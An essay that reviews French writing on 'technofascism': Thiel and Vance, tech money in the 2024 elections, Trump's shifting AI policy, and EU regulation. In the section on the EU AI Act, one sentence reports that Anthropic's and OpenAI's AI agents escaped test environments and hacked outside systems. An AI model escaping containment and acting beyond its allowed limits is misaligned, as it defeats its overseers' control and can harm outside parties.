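Tesquet says that Thiel largely financed Vance's winning 2022 Senate campaign. That is a fair description of the Republican primary, and Thiel did make Vance a serious candidate, but Vance also needed Trump and the party establishment to win the seat. He was behind in the primary polls until Trump endorsed him less than three weeks before the vote. In the general election, a fund linked to Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, spent more than $30 million to help him, about twice Thiel's total.

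Vance made his most quoted statement on government during that campaign. Missika (2025), in *J. D. Vance, idéologue fasciste*, recalls that in September 2021 he told the podcaster Jack Murphy that his side should seize the administrative state, fire its civil servants and replace them with "our own people". If the courts objected, the president should defy them and let the judges try to enforce their rulings. Vance mentioned Yarvin by name in the same conversation, so in this case neoreaction did reach a future vice president. Missika argues that the administration has been carrying out this programme since January 2025. His best example is the deportation of Venezuelans to El Salvador after Judge James Boasberg forbade it.

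Yet Missika traces Vance's ideas to Patrick Deneen, a Catholic political theorist far from Silicon Valley. Deneen wants morality to limit individual rights and dislikes the rule of the market nearly as much as progressive liberalism. A follower of Deneen cannot easily agree with Thiel that the market should organise society.

Thiel's patronage would show control if Vance had acted for him against his own interests, but there is no public example of that. In February 2024 Vance called for the break-up of Google and praised Lina Khan, the competition regulator whom many investors detested. This is weak evidence of independence, because Thiel dislikes Google too. A stronger reason to doubt Thiel's control is that Vance needs his money less than he once did. Thiel gave nothing to Trump's 2024 campaign, while Vance owes his office to Trump and would need Republican primary voters to succeed him.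 Thiel can probably reach the vice president whenever he likes, but that is much less influence than the word "creation" suggests.

### Belief and business

Hadjadji and Tesquet differ over how far belief drives men like Thiel. Hadjadji gives the materialist reading, in which ideology, including Thiel's biblical language, hides business interests. She thinks Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft want their share of the defence budget. She wants the left to focus its resistance on what these companies will leave behind, such as ever larger data centres, privatised infrastructure and higher electricity bills for nearby households.

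Her claim that defence is now the main source of growth for the four big companies is wrong. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together take in more than a trillion dollars a year, mostly from shopping, advertising and commercial customers. The Pentagon's largest cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion over several years, and they share it with Oracle. Defence matters far more to Palantir and SpaceX. Her emphasis on data centres and energy is better justified, since all four companies need huge amounts of both and depend on governments for permits.

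Tesquet gives belief more weight than Hadjadji does. He thinks these men experience the present as a threat to their existence and confuse the end of the world with their own end. But he complains that Thiel's seminars on the Antichrist get more attention than his investment in uranium enrichment, and he agrees that Thiel's portfolio can be read as a political manifesto. He and Hadjadji therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both connect the investments to the beliefs, but Hadjadji thinks the beliefs are a cover, while Tesquet thinks they are what the investments express.

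The two readings can be told apart only when belief costs money. Musk is the best candidate, because Tesla's European sales fell sharply in 2025 while he was promoting nationalist parties there, and an owner who cared only about profit would probably have stopped. For most other executives, belief and profit favor the same actions. Missika objected that these pragmatists would adapt to a Democratic victory in the midterms. The Democrats have now won, so that prediction will soon be tested.

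Miranda presents neoreaction as the ideological matrix of Trump's second term, but Boussac points out that nobody has measured how its ideas are received beyond very small circles. She contrasts this with Lisa McGirr's *Suburban Warriors*, which showed that conservative ideas changed American politics once they had taken root in people's daily lives. The objection is stronger against Miranda than against Hadjadji and Tesquet, because a plan for using executive power may need only a few dozen well-placed readers, far fewer than a mass movement needs. It also bears on whether the coalition can survive Trump. Miranda himself sees no sign that anyone else could hold its factions together, and Vance, whose tech allies have few followers among Republican voters, will find it difficult.

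### Who paid for 2024

Hadjadji also claims that hundreds of millions of dollars from the technology industry, particularly crypto, were decisive in Trump's re-election. This conflates the presidential and congressional elections. Fairshake, the main crypto PAC, and its affiliates spent around $130 million on races for Congress and stayed out of the presidential race. Chris Larsen, co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, gave more than $10 million to help Kamala Harris. Hadjadji describes crypto as the leading source of private funding. That description probably comes from a finding by the advocacy group Public Citizen that crypto firms supplied nearly half of the money corporations gave directly, but rich individuals give far more than corporations do.

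Musk is a much stronger example, having spent about $290 million in the 2024 election cycle, most of it to elect Trump. Harris and her allies still outspent Trump's side, and Trump won all seven swing states. Musk's money may have helped in a close state such as Pennsylvania, but nobody has shown that Trump would have lost without it.

Crypto money had a clearer effect on Congress. Fairshake's network spent $40 million in Ohio to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted the industry. It also gave about $10 million each to two Democratic Senate candidates who were friendlier to crypto. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so the money may not have decided the race. But other senators could see that the industry might spend heavily against them too if they opposed it. In June 2025 eighteen Democrats joined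 Republicans to pass the industry's bill on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. The industry bought influence in both parties, as the theory of state capture would predict, and it didn't need an authoritarian doctrine to do so.

### AI policy as a test of capture

If tech leaders had captured the government, its AI policy should follow their wishes even where Trump's voters object. At first, the policy did match their wishes. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Several of Trump's Silicon Valley donors had attacked that order. But the Republican platform had also promised to repeal it, so Trump may equally have been keeping an ordinary campaign pledge.

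David Sacks fits the idea of capture better. Trump's AI and crypto adviser worked for the government part-time while remaining a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Citing an ethics memo, Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and the firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. In November 2025 the New York Times counted hundreds of technology investments he had kept, many linked to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Selling the crypto removed the most obvious problem, but he was still helping to write the rules for an industry he had a stake in.

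The tech camp mainly wanted preemption, meaning federal action to override or block state laws on AI. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws to their budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Bannon and many Republican governors had campaigned against the moratorium, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led the move to strike it out after a compromise collapsed. The dispute complicates the idea that shared enemies hold the coalition together, because Bannon saw Sacks's friends as the enemy, rather than the state regulators Sacks was fighting.

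Three weeks later the industry did much better with the AI Action Plan, which the White House could issue without a vote. Krishnan shaped the plan, according to Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026). The plan promised faster permits for data centres and power supply, help with exports, and less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules. It also recommended government testing of models for national security risks, but most of it reads like the list of material interests Hadjadji describes.

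In December Republican leaders failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill, so Trump issued an executive order. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. The attorney general was to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The commerce secretary was to list the "onerous" laws, and states that had them could lose part of their federal broadband funding. Six of the order's nine sections gave a role to Sacks's government post. The order is the clearest case of capture in this story, because the administration was pursuing an industry demand that the Senate had rejected almost unanimously.

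Still, Trump's order exempted state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own AI purchases from the preemption law that Sacks was to help draft. These exemptions answered some of the objections that had sunk the moratorium. New York's governor signed a law on advanced models later that month despite the order. The tech leaders had fared much better when Trump could act alone than when Congress had to vote.

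### A divided industry and a changeable president

During 2026 it became harder to describe the tech industry as a single camp. Anthropic objected to contract wording that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law allowed mass surveillance through commercial data. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies on 1 May, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) puts the number at eight.

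The rivals gained business from the dispute, which fits Hadjadji's reading of their motives. But the government set the terms and punished a supplier that refused them, which is difficult to describe as capture and is the reverse of Tesquet's picture of a company that swallows the state. Neumann's explanation, a mixture of profit and fear, comes closer. The companies also fight one another in elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund a PAC that opposes most state regulation, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports it.

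The investors who had shaped the early policy also left their posts. Reuters reported on 26 March that Sacks was stepping down, weeks after he had urged the United States to "declare victory and get out" of the Iran war. He became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to The Daily Signal. Krishnan left at the end of June. By then Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Industry still had access, but part-ownership by the state is hardly a libertarian policy.

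In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. He had postponed an earlier version, and the final one cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and kept it voluntary. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the order the industry's "latest victory". Two days later the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The industry groups' opposition is evidence against the claim that the industry has captured Congress.

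By September some of the best-known AI executives were asking for more oversight than Trump wanted. Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, reported that Trump blamed "negative forces" for predictions he said would not come true, though he did not rule out some guardrails. A day later he played down the need for them, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the populist Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their own AI bill.

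Trump continued to shift between accepting and opposing AI rules. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early November he changed his tone, saying he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

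The results so far are lenient. Six companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Two of the task force's three vice chairs have worked in the technology business. Scott Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael was an executive at Uber until 2017. It is a familiar sign of capture when companies choose their own auditors and people from the same business oversee the process.

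Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, present the arrangement as closer to mandatory. They write that a bill requiring government approval before the release of advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both descriptions may be right, because the rules are voluntary on paper but companies have good reason to follow them after what happened to Anthropic. That gives Trump personal leverage over the industry, which he can use for safety, for the Pentagon or without any particular aim.

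The bill is Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious proposals before Congress in December 2026. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Eighteen months earlier, overriding state laws had been the tech camp's main demand. The Democrats' new majorities should make it easier to bring such a bill to a vote, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

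## What the authors see coming for Europe and for democracy

The European Union already has the kind of AI law that Congress is still debating, and it can fine American platforms. Hadjadji and Tesquet count this among the reasons for the Trump administration's hostility, but they put more weight on what the EU represents. Russia and China are already authoritarian, they argue, so Europe is the last stronghold of the liberal democracy that technofascists want to leave behind. The EU is also a federation whose members have so far moved forward more or less together, and its opponents can try to divide them.

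Missika suggested a simpler explanation, that a country of 50 million people is easier to dominate than a bloc of 450 million. But he acknowledged that this doesn't explain why Washington quarrels over ideology only with Europe, while elsewhere it looks for commercial partners, even among dictatorships. The authors reply that it does so because Europe is democratic. The administration's choice of allies supports their view. If it only wanted a weak Europe, it could back anyone who divides the bloc, but it backs the nationalist right.

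### From union to private jurisdictions

The authors expect the pressure to continue even if power returns to national capitals. In their account, the EU first breaks up into sovereign states, which compete for capital through their taxes, rules and security. Private organisations then join the competition, offering policing, courts and other core state services that match or surpass the state's own. Finally, national sovereignty becomes obsolete, and market competition determines which forms of government survive. The nation-state is only a stage in this process, which makes the nationalists' talk of restoring nations misleading.

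However, most people who want the first step do not want the last. The authors said in January 2026 that national conservatives and post-liberals were setting the coalition's agenda. A nationalist government that had just regained control of its borders from Brussels would have little reason to hand that control to a company. The thesis therefore holds only if the libertarians later win an argument they were losing at the time.

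Their model for the last step is the Network State, from a 2022 book by the investor Balaji Srinivasan. An online community forms around a shared ideology and finances itself with cryptocurrency. It buys pieces of land around the world, governs them through a blockchain, and seeks diplomatic recognition as a country. A related idea is Freedom Cities, up to ten new cities that Trump proposed in 2023 to build on federal land. Companies have since lobbied for exemptions from federal regulation inside them. The authors, who also use the term for cities abroad, think the technofascists see the American attack on Venezuela and the threats to annex Greenland as chances to seize oil, minerals and sites for data centres, and to found Freedom Cities there.

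Very little of this exists. Arena Magazine's *Building Atlantis* recounts how Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with Thiel's backing to build self-governing settlements in international waters. The institute never produced a working settlement. Friedman now runs Pronomos Capital, a fund for charter cities, which are new towns with their own legal rules.

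One of the fund's investments, Próspera, is further along. It is a private zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own business regulations and arbitration. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind it in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating and demanded up to $10.7 billion in compensation. A claim of that size gives the company real power over a poor country, but the claim rests on a trade agreement between governments. In Texas, residents around SpaceX's launch site, most of them connected to the company, voted 212 to 6 in May 2025 to become the city of Starbase, but it is still an ordinary municipality under Texas law.

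The Nerd Reich's podcast episode *You Don't Need Democracy If You Don't Have People*, with Quinn Slobodian, presents these schemes as a road map for billionaires to leave democratic nations. In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), Slobodian counts more than 5,400 special economic zones worldwide, so territories with their own business rules are common. But governments created nearly all of them to attract investment. The authors add that the founders of network states look for places with weak institutions, which makes France or Germany an unlikely site. The attack on the European Union is better documented than any move toward private territories in Europe, which remain an aspiration.

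### Vance in Paris and Munich

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the tech industry, reports that he complained about the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. He also said the administration "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. Deseret News (2025) reported that he called content moderation "authoritarian censorship" and refused to sign the summit's final statement. Britain's Labour government did not sign either, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of ideology.

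The speech also had a respectable economic argument behind it. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a case for "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies may try out a technology without first proving it safe. The Associated Press report *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described it as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. But European leaders were already moving in Vance's direction. Macron had just announced €109 billion, mostly private money, for data centres in France. On the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted a work programme that dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Régnauld argues that accounts of the Paris clash overplay the confrontation and miss that everyone there wanted to digitise everything, whatever the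 consequences.

Vance hardly mentioned technology in his Munich speech three days later, which *Munich Security Conference 2025 Speech by JD Vance and Selected Reactions* (Franke, 2025) prints in full. He said he worried most about "the threat from within" Europe, its retreat from values it shares with America, more than about Russia or China. He cited Romania's cancelled presidential election, German police raids over online posts, and a British man convicted after praying silently near an abortion clinic. He called mass migration the most urgent challenge. He also said "there is no room for firewalls", alluding to the refusal of Germany's other parties to work with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). He joked that if American democracy could survive ten years of Greta Thunberg's scolding, Europeans could survive a few months of Elon Musk. He met the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel,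 nine days before the German election.

The free-speech argument is worth considering, because annulling an election is a drastic step, even over suspected Russian interference, and Franke grants in the foreword that many of the concerns in the volume's speeches are legitimate. Other parts of Vance's case were weaker. He said the Scottish government had warned people that private prayer in their own homes might break the law, but its letters did not mention prayer. The administration was also not defending free speech as a general principle, since in the same week the White House barred Associated Press reporters from the Oval Office because the agency would not adopt the name "Gulf of America".

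### The strategy document and Musk's candidates

Tesquet sees the US National Security Strategy, which the White House published in early December 2025, as the Munich speech turned into doctrine. He says the strategy explicitly names Europe as America's ideological adversary, but this overstates its position, because it calls Europe strategically and culturally vital to the United States. Verdier also overstated its position when he said it asked American diplomats to support nationalist parties in all 27 EU countries.

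The document does warn of Europe's "civilizational erasure", complain of "regulatory suffocation", and welcome the growing influence of "patriotic European parties". It also lists "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations" among American aims. This makes interference in allies' politics American policy, so Tesquet is right about the substance.

Armida van Rij of the Centre for European Reform argues in *Europe faces a pincer attack from White House ideologues* (The Guardian, 2026) that the strategy could steer State Department money towards far-right parties. She also cites a leaked version that named Austria, Hungary, Italy and Poland as countries to pull away from the EU. The White House denied that any other version existed. If the leak is genuine, it is the best documentary evidence for the first step of the fragmentation thesis. As far as anyone has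 reported, neither version proposes the private jurisdictions that are supposed to come later.

American endorsements have had modest results so far and have not brought the collapse that the authors fear noticeably closer. Musk declared in December 2024 that only the AfD could save Germany, then hosted Weidel on X and spoke by video at a party rally. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in February 2025, double its previous share but close to what polls had shown before he intervened, and the other parties kept it out of government. In Britain, Musk called for Nigel Farage to be replaced as leader of Reform UK weeks after the two had discussed a donation. Viktor Orbán, the administration's closest friend in the EU, lost Hungary's election in April 2026 even though Vance had gone to Budapest to support him.

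### The fine on X

The authors' more prosaic explanation is European regulation, mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA. It found that X's blue tick misled users about who had been verified, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data, but none of these findings concerned what users may say.

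American officials still described the fine as censorship. Before the decision, Vance complained that the EU was punishing X for "not engaging in censorship", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. The day after the decision, Musk wrote that the EU "should be abolished and sovereignty returned to individual countries". Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Van Rij sees the bans as proof that the interests of Silicon Valley and the White House have converged. The bans are also hard to reconcile with the free-speech argument, since the government was penalising people for what they had advocated.

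The timing of Musk's post supports the commercial explanation. So does an interviewee's remark in Green European Journal's *Glimpses Into Another Tech* that Musk cultivates politicians who promise not to restrict American technology companies. His support for the AfD began a year before the fine, but the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, so that support could also have been commercially motivated. He had both ideological and commercial reasons to want a weaker EU throughout, and we can't tell from his behaviour which mattered more.

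### Was the AI Act almost harmless?

In the January 2026 interview, the authors dismissed the EU's AI Act as "almost harmless" and unused. Hadjadji had been less definite in 2024, when she told Tech Won't Save Us that some people considered it a great step forward for consumers and others found it unambitious.

The remark was fair about where European policy was heading. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Parliament and the member states accepted the delay in principle the following spring. Companies' obligations for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had applied since August 2025, but largely through a voluntary code of practice that Meta declined to sign.

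"Unused" was also accurate, but the authors left out one reason for it. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. The Commission could still lose, because some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web. But the Act is no longer almost harmless for these two leading AI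 companies, since it exposes them to fines and limits on sales. People whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan will wait longer for the Act's protection.

The investigations would also test the authors' account of American motives. Earlier in 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. If his administration defends the company against Brussels anyway, that would suggest it is driven more by hostility to European regulation than by loyalty to political friends.

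### French imitators and French precedents

The authors think the American method is already reaching France. They describe Sarah Knafo, a member of the European Parliament for Éric Zemmour's far-right party Reconquête, as a rather crude imitator of American strategies, "almost cosplay". They also expect foreign campaigns to make French nationalists look modern and respectable, as Musk tried to do for Weidel. They point to American statements about Marine Le Pen's trial.

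Hadjadji sees French political finance law as one important brake. Companies may not fund parties or candidates, and an individual may give at most €4,600 to candidates in an election and €7,500 a year to parties. Nobody can legally give a French candidate the kind of financial backing Thiel gave Vance. The authors say this is why the billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin, who made his fortune with the gift-box company Smartbox, works at the edge of electoral politics. His Périclès project pays for training, networks and cultural influence on the right, and L'Humanité revealed that its planned budget was €150 million over ten years. The authors think this indirect route slows him down.

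Verdier added two more safeguards, the rules on political advertising and the GDPR, and warned that all three could fail. He recalled visiting Michael Bloomberg's headquarters during the 2020 Democratic primaries, where staff targeted voters with a database of more than 200 facts about each American. Bloomberg is an odd example of the power of money, since he spent about a billion dollars, won only American Samoa on Super Tuesday, and withdrew the next day. Musk's losing bet on the 2026 midterms also suggests that money has limited power in elections. Spending caps may therefore protect France less than Hadjadji thinks, and media ownership may matter more, because caps on donations don't restrict what an owner broadcasts all year. Missika pointed to CNews, the channel controlled by the billionaire Vincent Bolloré, as an imitation of Fox News.

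Régnauld worries that the focus on Musk and Thiel makes the problem look foreign, and he objects to the idea of imitation. He finds the same politics in France, from the "extreme centre" to the far right. His examples include a 2024 speech in which Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, used the word "simplification" 24 times while presenting AI in public administration, and the police's illegal use of facial recognition. Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), a programme with Régnauld, adds Stérin, the essayists Laurent Alexandre and Olivier Babeau, and even promoters of "digital sovereignty". Including this last group stretches the category a long way, since wanting a French alternative to Amazon's servers is compatible with almost any politics.

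The objection applies more to the emphasis of *Apocalypse Nerds* than to Hadjadji's work as a whole. In her 2024 interview she called Macron's "start-up nation" an unprecedented attack on the welfare state. She said private consultants had earned large sums digitising public services, which some people could then no longer access. She also criticised France for becoming the first country in Europe to legalise algorithmic video surveillance, ahead of the 2024 Olympics. She thought one reason was the wish to build up French security companies. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, hired staff from the French financial regulator.

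She overstated some of this. France still spends a larger share of its income on social protection than almost any other rich country, so the welfare state has survived the attack. But her criticism poses a problem for the later book, because austerity, surveillance and a state modelled on a company all appeared under a president who defends the EU and multilateral institutions. If these are signs of technofascism, the concept covers a good deal of ordinary European government. Otherwise, the evidence for technofascism has to come from the attack on democracy itself.

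### Data centres and a new utopia

*Apocalypse Nerds* ends with two pages about local solidarity and empathy as ways to respond. Verdier liked these pages but asked whether such responses were enough for a geopolitical struggle. Hadjadji conceded that the book could have been clearer. She wants the left to resist data centres and to oppose more openly the concentration of AI in a few companies. She would not stop public researchers or local AI projects. But she thinks Marxists who expected technology to emancipate people were wrong, at least under present conditions. She also thinks the left needs its own idea of the future, including a practical route beyond capitalism.

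Local resistance to data centres can work. Data Center Watch, which tracks the industry, estimates that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. Régnauld welcomes such campaigns but considers them insufficient. French activists counted about fifteen campaigns at scattered sites in December 2025, and Bordeaux's Green city government has backed a huge data centre. The French are also among the world's most active users of generative AI, so it is hard to persuade them to reject it outright. Régnauld proposes democratic control over how technology is designed, through unions and public services, along with public ownership of essential infrastructure and a right not to digitise.

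Verdier, who blames AI's owners, thinks open-source models, public research and public infrastructure could have produced a different kind of AI. Disconnect calls for countries to enforce their rules strictly and pay for alternatives to American services, while van Rij wants Europe to form closer partnerships with democracies such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. She also points out that European leaders already censor themselves for fear of losing American military protection for their own countries or for Ukraine. Hadjadji's remedies, such as towns refusing data centres, do not reduce that military dependence or give ministries another cloud supplier.
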